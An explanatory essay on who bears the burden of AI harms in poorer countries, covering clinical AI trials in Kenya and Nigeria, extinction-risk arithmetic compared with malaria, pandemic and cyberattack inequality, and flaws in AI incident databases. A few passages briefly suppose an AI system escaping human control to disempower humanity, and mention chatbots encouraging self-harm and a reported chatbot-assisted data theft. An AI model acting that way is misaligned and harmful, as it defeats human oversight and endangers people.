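Facebook's neglect of Myanmar made a failure of content moderation there more likely. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015. In 2021, *The New York Times* reported on internal documents suggesting that 87% of Facebook's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had about 10% of its daily users. Facebook said the figures were incomplete. If they are roughly right, users elsewhere had much less protection from the same product.

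Similar systems can contribute to violence in rich countries. In Germany, the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook were followed by more attacks on refugees in places where more people used the site, and that the link weakened during local internet outages. In Myanmar, the killing was on a larger scale, and the army carried it out, with no court or police force able to stop it.

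There is much less evidence about faked videos. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup a week after the broadcast of a video of the ailing president that some critics called a deepfake, though nobody has shown that it was one. The suspicion may have added to the unrest, but one anecdote about distrust can't show how much violence AI-generated media causes.

### Lower adoption, and advice where there was none

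People in poorer countries use AI less, which protects them from some of its failures. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in late 2025, compared with about 14% in the global South. If chatbots failed equally often and equally badly in both, they would do a little over half as much harm per person in the South. This protection will shrink as adoption grows, and it doesn't cover harms that also reach people who don't use AI, such as a cancelled ration card or an attack by a mob that organised on social media.

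Countries that use AI less also miss out on its benefits. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD is 3.9. A medical AI system should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, because even one that is worse than a good doctor could save lives where the alternative is an overworked health worker or nobody.

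*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) compares answers from five AI models with those of local clinicians, using 5,609 clinical questions collected from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), the models generally gave better answers at far lower cost, although they did slightly worse in the local language. Better answers don't necessarily make patients healthier, however.

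Researchers have studied that further step most closely at Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, used a tool that checked their notes and suggested changes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The research team included staff from Penda Health and from OpenAI, whose model the tool used, but independent physicians rated the visits.

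An earlier version of the tool sometimes gave potentially harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found such advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 cases. Some errors occurred because the model did not account for local conditions. For example, it flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

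However, the clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns in 547 cases (37%), and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 of them. Harmful advice reached the final notes in fewer cases (67), but the difference doesn't measure the net health benefit because one serious error can outweigh many minor corrections. The reviewers found no patients harmed by the advice.

A randomised trial gives a better estimate of the effect on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a later version of the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from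 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one more.

The trial found clearer improvements in paperwork, with reviewers judging diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better in the AI group. Using the model cost about four cents per patient, excluding any other costs of the tool, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

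Better notes may partly explain why some earlier results looked so favourable. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Kano, Nigeria, in which health workers wrote a care plan, consulted an AI model and then revised the plan if they wished. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also rated some of the plans from the written records alone.

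The academics preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Health workers followed about a third of its recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Having health workers check the advice therefore provided little protection.

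None of this suggests that clinical AI has caused much harm in these settings, and it may have helped a little. But the studies took place in private urban clinics, and in Kano a physician treated every patient without using the AI's advice. A rural patient who asks a chatbot instead of travelling to a clinic could benefit more, or be harmed much more.

Even the Kenyan trial was too small to measure the rare, severe harms that can account for most of the DALYs lost. Six patients died during the study, and reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

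## Who would bear the burden of an AI catastrophe?

About 83% of the world's people live in lower-income countries, so most victims of a worldwide AI catastrophe would probably live there too. This is the strongest reply to the charge that AI safety research neglects those countries. If researchers in London or San Francisco prevent a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, they protect roughly five people in lower-income countries for every one in a rich country, even if the researchers never had lower-income countries in mind.

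The strength of the reply depends heavily on how likely such a catastrophe is, which is the part of the argument experts disagree about most.

### Why poorer countries might worry about advanced AI

Some of the people who make this argument work in Africa, including Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety from Nairobi. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six risks from systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people: harsher economic conditions, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death. The paper's definition of the Global South excludes China.

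For each of the first five risks, they point to an existing weakness that would let the same technology do more damage in lower-income countries. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020, for example, and foreign governments already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan. An armed group there could get AI weapons from a sponsor instead of building them. An autocrat could use AI agents to track dissidents, and could use AI weapons to fire on protesters without the risk that soldiers would refuse the order. Courts, data protection laws and civil society groups are often too weak to stop him.

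Abungu and colleagues' economic argument is more doubtful. Poorer countries have traditionally grown by selling cheap labour, and they expect companies in rich countries to automate that work and bring it home. But generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). These figures cover only existing jobs, so a country with few exposed jobs could still lose the factories and call centres it was counting on for future growth.

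Mass death is a different kind of risk because it doesn't depend on any local weakness. An AI system that escaped human control and tried to disempower humanity would be as dangerous in Oslo as in Niamey. Poorer countries have a large stake in preventing this mainly because so many people live there. Abungu and colleagues add that it would be particularly unjust for people to die from a technology that others built and mostly benefited from.

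They also doubt that national laws could protect these countries. People can use a virtual private network to get around a national ban on an online model, and the data centres that run the model may be abroad. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western states.

Poorer countries may be reluctant to pursue AI safety if they think it slows development. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) calls this a "false dichotomy" and argues that many safety measures are prerequisites for lasting benefits. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) supports the claim with examples from other technologies. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never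 operated. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan blame such failures on neglect of local risks, and they credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, partly to security that users trusted.

These examples fit the argument only loosely. Politics helped to stop the Bataan nuclear plant, which the Philippine government shelved in 1986 after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, who had ordered it, and the Chernobyl explosion. M-PESA grew quickly partly because Kenya's central bank let it start before detailed rules for mobile money existed. The general point is still plausible, since people tend to abandon a service that loses their savings. But it supports local work on reliability and fraud more directly than it supports research in San Francisco on catastrophes.

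### The expected burden of extinction

A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to count, but we can estimate its burden by multiplying the loss by its probability:

expected DALYs per year = people × years of life each would lose × yearly probability

The most extreme case is human extinction. The world's 8.2 billion people would otherwise live about 40 more years each, so extinction would eliminate 328 billion years of life. If AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the expected burden is about 33 million DALYs a year. Lower-income countries would bear at least 83% of this, or 27 million, and probably a little more because their people are younger.

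Malaria is a useful comparison because almost all of its burden falls on lower-income countries. It caused about 55.2 million DALYs in 2021 (uncertainty range 21.8 million to 108.3 million), according to *Global, regional, and national disease burden of arthropod-borne diseases*. *Malaria in the 21st Century* gives a lower estimate of 45 million a year.

| Yearly risk of extinction from AI | Risk over a century | Expected DALYs per year | Compared with malaria in 2021 |
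|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.33 million | less than 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 33 million | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 330 million | 6 times |

The rows differ only in the probability of extinction, but the expected burden ranges from trivial compared with malaria's to far larger. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* puts the total from all diseases and injuries in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected burden would be about 12% of that total. It would equal malaria's at a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,900.

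Expert forecasts fall on both sides of that line. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and its AI experts gave a median of 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600, or 16 million and 128 million expected DALYs a year. A funder who trusted the superforecasters would rank malaria above extinction, and one who trusted the AI experts would do the reverse. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so both groups might give different answers today.

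The way we count lost years also matters, though much less. The 40 years used here is roughly how much longer people alive today can expect to live, on average. Studies of disease burden use a reference lifespan of nearly 90 years, which would raise all the extinction figures by about 40%. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the expected burden would then be about 46 million DALYs, close to the lower estimate for malaria.

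The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Abungu and colleagues count the loss of future generations, and note that many ethnic communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for them. Anyone who gives those lives much weight will consider extinction a far higher priority than malaria, even if its probability is very low. How much weight to give them is a moral choice that better forecasts can't settle.

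The case for studying catastrophes rests only partly on extinction. A pandemic with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1% of humanity would have the same expected burden as a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of extinction. Such a pandemic is also easier to imagine, because COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of humanity in two years. In a disaster that most people survive, the number of deaths in each country depends partly on its hospitals, its government and how soon it gets medicines.

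### Would poorer countries lose more?

COVID-19 is the best recent test of whether the same disaster does more damage in poorer countries. The WHO estimated that the pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected without it) in 2020 and 2021. The estimate includes people who died of other conditions because hospitals were too full to treat them.

| Income group | Share of excess deaths | Approximate share of world population |
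|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 9% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 43% |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 32% |
| High | 15% | 16% |

Lower-income countries had 85% of the deaths and about 84% of the people, so the average person there was hardly more likely to die than someone in a rich country. WHO attributed 4.7 million of the deaths to India, which the Indian government rejected as far too high. Without India, the death rate in lower-income countries would have been below that of rich ones. The figures for the poorest countries are especially uncertain because many of them don't register most deaths, so WHO had to estimate them with a model.

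The totals were similar, but the people who died in lower-income countries tended to be younger. COVID-19 mostly kills old people, and rich countries have many more of them. In 2020 the World Bank economist Gabriel Demombynes compared reported deaths in 26 countries and found that people aged 70 or over accounted for 87% of deaths in high-income countries but only 37% in lower-income ones. Younger populations in lower-income countries explained only part of the gap. A later review by Andrew Levin and colleagues found that an infected person of a given age was about twice as likely to die in a developing country as in a rich one. Each death at a younger age adds more DALYs, so the burden was more unequal than the number of deaths.

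Poorer countries' younger populations gave them some protection from COVID-19, but would not protect them from a pandemic that was equally dangerous at every age. The 1918 influenza, which killed many young adults, is a better guide to such a disease than COVID-19. Using death records from 1918, Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a similar virus would kill about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. The exact share is doubtful because medicine and incomes have improved since 1918, but an engineered pandemic could probably be more unequal than COVID-19 was.

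Vaccine delays added to the inequality. Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials in December 2020. Ghana received the first delivery from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, in late February 2021. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three quarters in high-income countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by then. Scientists had already developed the vaccines, so those deaths came from failures of production and distribution.

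Cyberattacks can also do more damage where defences are weak. In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost the country about 2.4% of a year's GDP, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. The World Bank classed Costa Rica as upper-middle-income at the time. The attackers didn't have the AI models of 2026, which are far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than anything available then.

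There is less evidence about attacks that relied on AI. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported a claim by the security firm Gambit that a hacker had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Some of the agencies denied a breach. One disputed case can't show that such attacks do more harm in poorer countries, and rich countries suffer serious attacks too.

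Poorer countries have far fewer people to respond to a catastrophe. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. That is about one team for every three million people in high-income countries, and one for more than 100 million in low-income countries. Cybersecurity spending is about $1 per person in India and Mexico, compared with $30 in the United States and Canada.

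Countries with fewer computers also have fewer targets for cyberattacks. A clinic that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to ransomware, although it can still lose power if an attack shuts down the grid. The most vulnerable countries may therefore be those that have moved their tax, health and payment systems online faster than they have secured them.

### Guesses and who gets to make them

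Critics of catastrophe research reply that its probabilities are guesses. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no record to show whether 1 in 10,000 is a better estimate than 1 in a million. Malaria estimates are uncertain too, but the highest is five times the lowest, while the probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 1,000. More discussion may not help much, since months of debate in the 2022 tournament did little to bring the superforecasters and the AI experts closer together.

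This is a good reason not to rank extinction risk against malaria confidently, but it doesn't justify ignoring extinction risk. A funder who spends nothing on it is also guessing, either that the risk is very low or that research can't reduce it.

The second guess, how much AI safety research lowers the risk, deserves more attention than it gets. Gulf Times' *WHO publishes malaria report 2025 showing deaths increase in 2024* reports an estimated 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that wider use of tools such as vaccines and improved bed nets helped prevent about a million more that year. No comparable figure exists for AI safety research. If it lowered a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 by a tenth, it would save about 3.3 million expected DALYs a year, but nobody can measure whether it has lowered the risk by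 a tenth, by half or not at all.

The best evidence on public opinion contradicts another objection, that distant risks crowd out present ones. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI wiping out humanity did not make readers less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Funders still face a trade-off, though, because money spent on distant risks can't also be spent on present ones.

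If a donor has a fixed budget for AI, funding catastrophe research leaves less money for present harms, including for research on Tigrinya translation. This isn't so if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on personal luxuries. Staff time is probably scarcer than money in small governments. If a ministry has three people who understand AI and sends two of them to meetings about frontier models, only one is left to check the welfare software.

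A harder objection to answer is that researchers and donors in rich countries decide which catastrophes to study, and people in Malawi can't vote them out or cut their budgets if they choose badly. African governments have published their own AI priorities, but private donors have no duty to follow them. Even someone who sincerely wants to protect Malawians may be wrong about what threatens them most.

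The companies that create the risk are also unaccountable to most of the people they endanger. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an American company risks human extinction, about 96% of those it endangers live elsewhere. They have no say in the decision and receive a much smaller share of the profits. This strengthens the case for research that restrains such companies, but it also makes it harder to justify letting people in the same few cities choose that research.

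Some leaders outside those cities want research and rules for the most advanced models. In November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said participants urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). This is evidence that the concern isn't confined to rich Western countries, but it is weaker evidence of what lower-income countries want, because Barbados is a high-income country and the guests included AI executives and ministers from Norway and Finland.

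### Preventing a disaster or withstanding it

The participants in Bridgetown also wanted stronger institutions for dealing with AI risks, particularly in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Keeping models under control helps prevent a disaster, while resilience limits the damage once something has gone wrong, for example by helping a country detect an outbreak, restore its computers or treat its patients. Even if everyone agrees that catastrophes should come first, research on them can therefore neglect poorer countries by overlooking resilience.

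Suppose two countries each face a 1 in 10 chance of a major cyberattack every year. An attack would cost the well-defended country 0.2% of its GDP and the poorly defended one 2.4%, so their expected yearly losses are 0.02% and 0.24%. If better safeguards on AI models halve each country's chance of an attack, the expected losses fall to 0.01% and 0.12%. If the poorly defended country instead gets backups and trained staff that reduce the damage from each attack by three quarters, its expected loss falls to 0.06%, while the other country's stays at 0.02%.

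In this example, safeguards help both countries, especially the weaker one. But backups and staff would cut the weaker country's expected loss by 0.18% of GDP, compared with 0.12% for safeguards. A government or donor in the well-defended country would still have a selfish reason to pay for safeguards, because it gains nothing from backups abroad. Research could therefore focus more on prevention even if nobody decided that poorer countries matter less.

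Pandemics are a partial exception. A laboratory in Kinshasa that identifies a new virus early gives the whole world more time to prepare, so rich countries have a reason to help pay for it. They have less reason to pay for oxygen in Kinshasa's hospitals, which would save local patients but do little to stop the virus from spreading.

Prevention is more valuable when it can stop nearly every attack. That is difficult with open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. A country can't rely on one company's refusal training if an attacker can choose a different model. However, prevention may be the only protection against an AI system that escapes human control and tries to disempower humanity, since hospitals and backups would be of little use.

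Closing part of the resilience gap requires money and staff more than research. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) reports that Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic have set up national incident response teams. Yet only 20% of low-income countries have such a team that is fully functional, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*.

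But they face questions that a laboratory in San Francisco has little reason to study. For example, can two technicians with an AI assistant keep a ministry's old software secure, and does the assistant still work when the internet connection fails? How can a health service detect an engineered virus in a city where testing wastewater would miss most people because few homes have sewers? Much of this work would fall outside the Singapore agenda, which is limited to technical research on general-purpose AI.

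Resilience is also useful even if an AI catastrophe never happens, which matters because people disagree about how likely one is. Safeguards against AI-designed viruses save lives only if someone would otherwise have used AI to make one. But a reliable oxygen supply helps a hospital during an ordinary outbreak, and a copy of its records helps it recover from an ordinary ransomware attack.

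## Can the burden of AI harm be measured as disease burden is?

Harms that AI already causes should be easier to measure than a catastrophe that may never happen. Researchers could estimate some of them much as they estimate the burden of disease, but nobody has the data to calculate a total for Malawi and compare it with Denmark's. The best candidates for such estimates are health harms from products that many countries use, such as chatbots. Harms from software that only one government uses are harder to assess, and some serious losses, such as a rigged election, can't be counted in a measure of health.

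An estimate for any country needs five things:

- a list of the harms to include
- a common unit for adding them up, such as the DALY
- exposure, or how many people each AI system affects
- a causal effect, or how much the system changes those people's risk
- a counterfactual, or what would have happened without the system

### AI as a risk factor

When measuring burden, AI is more like smoking than like a disease. A death certificate usually gives lung cancer as the cause, not smoking. Similarly, if a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an AI mistranslation and dies, the cause of death is the infection. Researchers therefore estimate how many lung cancer deaths would not have happened if nobody smoked. The Global Burden of Disease study makes such estimates for 88 risk factors, including tobacco and air pollution.

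The calculation starts from two numbers. The first, p, is the share of people exposed to the risk factor. The second, RR, is their relative risk, or how many times as likely they are to suffer the harm as unexposed people. If unexposed people have a risk of r, the average risk in the whole population is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the exposure it would be r. The difference between the two, as a share of the average risk, is the attributable fraction:

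attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

In an invented example, a country loses a million DALYs a year to infections, and a fifth of its people get medical advice from a chatbot (p = 0.2). If bad advice makes them lose 1.5 times as many DALYs per person as everyone else (RR = 1.5), the attributable fraction is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%, so about 91,000 DALYs are attributable to the chatbot. If good advice makes them lose a tenth fewer DALYs per person than everyone else (RR = 0.9), the fraction is −0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about −2%, which means the country would lose about 20,000 more DALYs without the chatbot.

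A national figure could show a net benefit even if the chatbot made a minority of users sicker. If nine in ten users had a relative risk of 0.85 and the remaining tenth, perhaps because they write in Tigrinya, had one of 1.35, the average would still be 0.9.

Relative risk is usually the hardest number to find. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are more likely to be ill already, so comparing users with non-users would overstate the harm the chatbot causes. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they are often too small to give a clear answer. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial of an AI tool in Nairobi clinics, the odds of treatment failure with AI were between 45% lower and 8% higher than without it. If a fifth of patients were exposed to such a tool, its attributable fraction for treatment failures would be between about −10% and +1.6%.

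Researchers also had far longer to study smoking. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began following about 40,000 British doctors in 1951, and the study continued for 50 years. Cigarettes changed little enough over that time for the results to remain useful. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a ten-year study of one chatbot would describe a product no longer in use. "Exposure to AI" also covers very different things, including a chatbot, a social media feed and a program that cancels ration cards, and each would need its own relative risk.

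The same facts can count as a benefit or a harm, depending on the counterfactual. For smoking, the obvious comparison is a world where nobody smokes, but for AI there is more than one reasonable comparison. A district might have 1,000 preventable deaths a year without a medical chatbot, 900 with the existing one, and 850 with one that worked as well in the local language as in English. The existing chatbot then saves 100 lives compared with having none, but its language failures lead to 50 more deaths than the better one would. A health minister deciding whether to allow chatbots needs the first comparison. The second is more useful for setting research priorities because it shows how many lives better safeguards and translation could save.

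### What incident databases leave out

Most public records of AI harm are in incident databases, which largely collect news stories. They don't include data on exposure, relative risk or a counterfactual, and their counts are a poor guide to where harm occurs.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AIAAIC incident repository when it had 905 incidents in May 2024. The United States accounted for 46.9% of them, the United Kingdom for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. Relative to population, the United States had about 86 times as many reported incidents as India. Americans use AI more, but not 86 times more, and part of the gap may arise because the repository sometimes lists an incident under the country where the system originated, even if it harmed people elsewhere.

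The AI Incident Database, another widely used collection, had no field for the affected country. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents, and that its most common sources were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. A wrongful loan refusal that only a Hausa-language radio station reported would have had little chance of being included.

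Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe how cases go missing. Their team includes Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database. An incident reaches a public database only if it passes through all six stages of a funnel:

1. Detection: the harm is noticeable.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
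3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

Their example of a case that would probably go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Each applicant knows only that the lender refused them. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

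Differences at each stage multiply. If 80% of cases pass each of the six stages in one country and 40% do in another, 26% (0.8⁶) of cases reach the database from the first country and 0.4% (0.4⁶) from the second. The first country would appear to have 64 times as many incidents even if both had the same number. These percentages are invented, but they show that a gap as large as the one between the United States and India could come mostly from differences in reporting.

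Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem. The OECD, which runs its own monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news, finds that they seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the same database could be used to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous or that it is becoming safer.

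News coverage also favours sudden events over slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably undercount gradual harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. None of the cases includes a child's own account.

An entry can cover anything from one person to a continent. OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026) is one entry in the monitor, although it summarizes INTERPOL's findings for all of Africa. The 55% isn't an attributable fraction, because it includes crimes that would have happened without AI.

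Covering more countries helps only if researchers also cover more languages. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed news from 27 countries to find risks that incident databases miss, but used only articles in English. Language coverage matters especially for fraud. The AI Incident Database (2026) notes that many scams imitate someone or something that people in a particular place trust, so reports in other languages are important for recognising them.

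Companies know about some failures that journalists never hear of, but they rarely disclose them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a harm in Malawi may never affect a company's share price.

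Incident databases are still useful for identifying kinds of harm. They can also provide a minimum count, since the true number of cases is rarely lower than the number recorded. But a low minimum for Eritrea is very weak evidence that few cases occur there.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because more people use it every year. Mengesha and colleagues borrow a solution from epidemiology. They ask a narrow question in the form "among these people or systems, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per year?" They then estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each has grown.

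They tried this on chatbot conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicide or self-harm, and on crashes involving self-driving vehicles on American roads:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| All conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
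| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Reported self-driving incidents | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

In both cases total harm rose, but harm per use fell by more than 40%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". It suggests safeguards are improving, though not fast enough to offset the growth in use.

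The crash count is fairly reliable because American regulators have required companies to report such crashes since 2021. The chatbot figures are much rougher. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had reported how often its models responded badly in tests. Mengesha and colleagues applied these rates to everyone in the United States who used any chatbot. OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations, so the totals may be too high. After allowing for uncertainty, the team gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59%, with 32% on the trend being unclear and 10% on both use and harm per use growing.

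Even so, the estimate is far more informative than the raw count. The AI Incident Database's harm count for the same question rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries. One was about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users, and the other was about chatbots that people had designed to promote harmful behaviour.

The same arithmetic could produce a figure for Kenya, but only by assuming that Kenyan ChatGPT users write about suicide as often as users elsewhere and that the model responds equally well in Kiswahili. Tests of safeguards in other languages make the second assumption doubtful. OpenAI could replace both assumptions with data by publishing its figures by country and language.

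This method faces a bigger obstacle in global comparisons. The method compares two periods in the same place, so a constant bias cancels out. If a database records 5% of cases in the United States in both years, it will still show the correct rate of growth. But if it records 5% in the United States and 0.1% in Malawi, a comparison between the two countries will be wrong by a factor of 50. A burden estimate depends on comparisons between countries.

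Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree. By that rule, nobody should publish a burden figure for human extinction, because proposed probabilities differ by more than that. In their tests, they could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, because criminals don't report how often they try and fail. Fraud is one of the harms that most concern African governments, so a burden table limited to what this method can measure would omit much of what those governments want to know.

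### Scoring severity without numbers

Counts also ignore how serious each case was. DALYs account for severity in health, but calculating them requires knowing how long each victim was ill or how early they died, which news stories seldom report. Two recent methods try to compare severity using rankings instead.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, started with 816 annotations that experts had made of incidents in the AIAAIC repository. They arranged nine groups of potential victims in order of how serious it is to harm them. Artists came lowest, users sixth, vulnerable groups seventh and the general public highest. Each type of harm then received a score based on which groups it affected. The mathematics of the score simplifies to:

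score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harms had an average rank of about 8.2, for a score of 0.85. Physical harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms 0.51. The score depends on who was harmed and does not reflect how severe the harm was or how many people suffered it. If an AI system killed one vulnerable person and bruised another, both cases would count equally.

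The order of the groups is a value judgement, which Vei and colleagues call illustrative and invite others to change. Swapping up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed which harms ranked highest, but larger changes to the order matter much more. Across all possible orders, the scores for physical and political harms could each range from 0.13 to 0.86. Someone who considers harm to vulnerable people worse than harm to the general public could therefore reasonably argue for putting physical harm first.

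*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred effects. Economists use a Lorenz curve to show how unequally a country's people share its income. The paper uses a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the curve to several dimensions, to analyse all three sets of ratings at once.

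Environmental harm ranked first on the zonoid measure, ahead of infrastructure, property and physical harm, but last when the team applied the earlier AI Harmonics score to the same incidents. The zonoid measure rises when incidents are concentrated at one level of severity, whether that level is high or low. Environmental harm ranked first because nearly all its incidents were equally mild. Its AI Harmonics score was 0.25, the score it would get if every incident were rated 1.

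If 100 incidents were spread evenly over the five positive levels of severity, 20 of them would be at the worst level, yet the zonoid measure would be zero. If all 100 were at the mildest level, the measure would be at its maximum. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, more cases or more victims. They suggest using the measure alongside others to choose what to examine more closely. That is a much more modest use than estimating burden, and even then a measure that puts the mildest category first could easily mislead.

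### Losses that aren't illness

Any single unit gives some harms more weight than others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people may tolerate different risks if they measure harm by quality of life instead of lives lost. The main difficulty with DALYs is that much of the harm AI causes isn't illness or death.

Lost income is the easiest of these harms to measure, but comparisons between victims still depend on the unit. According to figures from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and INTERPOL, the average American scam victim lost more than 100 times as many dollars as the average victim of a Kenyan SIM swap. In days of average income, the American lost only about three times as much. DALYs would count neither loss unless it made somebody ill, for example because a parent could no longer pay for a child's medicine.

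Lost rights are harder to count. If software wrongly cancels a family's ration card and an official restores it a month later, DALYs count any malnutrition but not the days spent queuing at government offices or the humiliation of being accused of fraud. If relatives fed the family in the meantime, the measured burden could be zero. A person also loses no healthy life when an identity system excludes them from voting.

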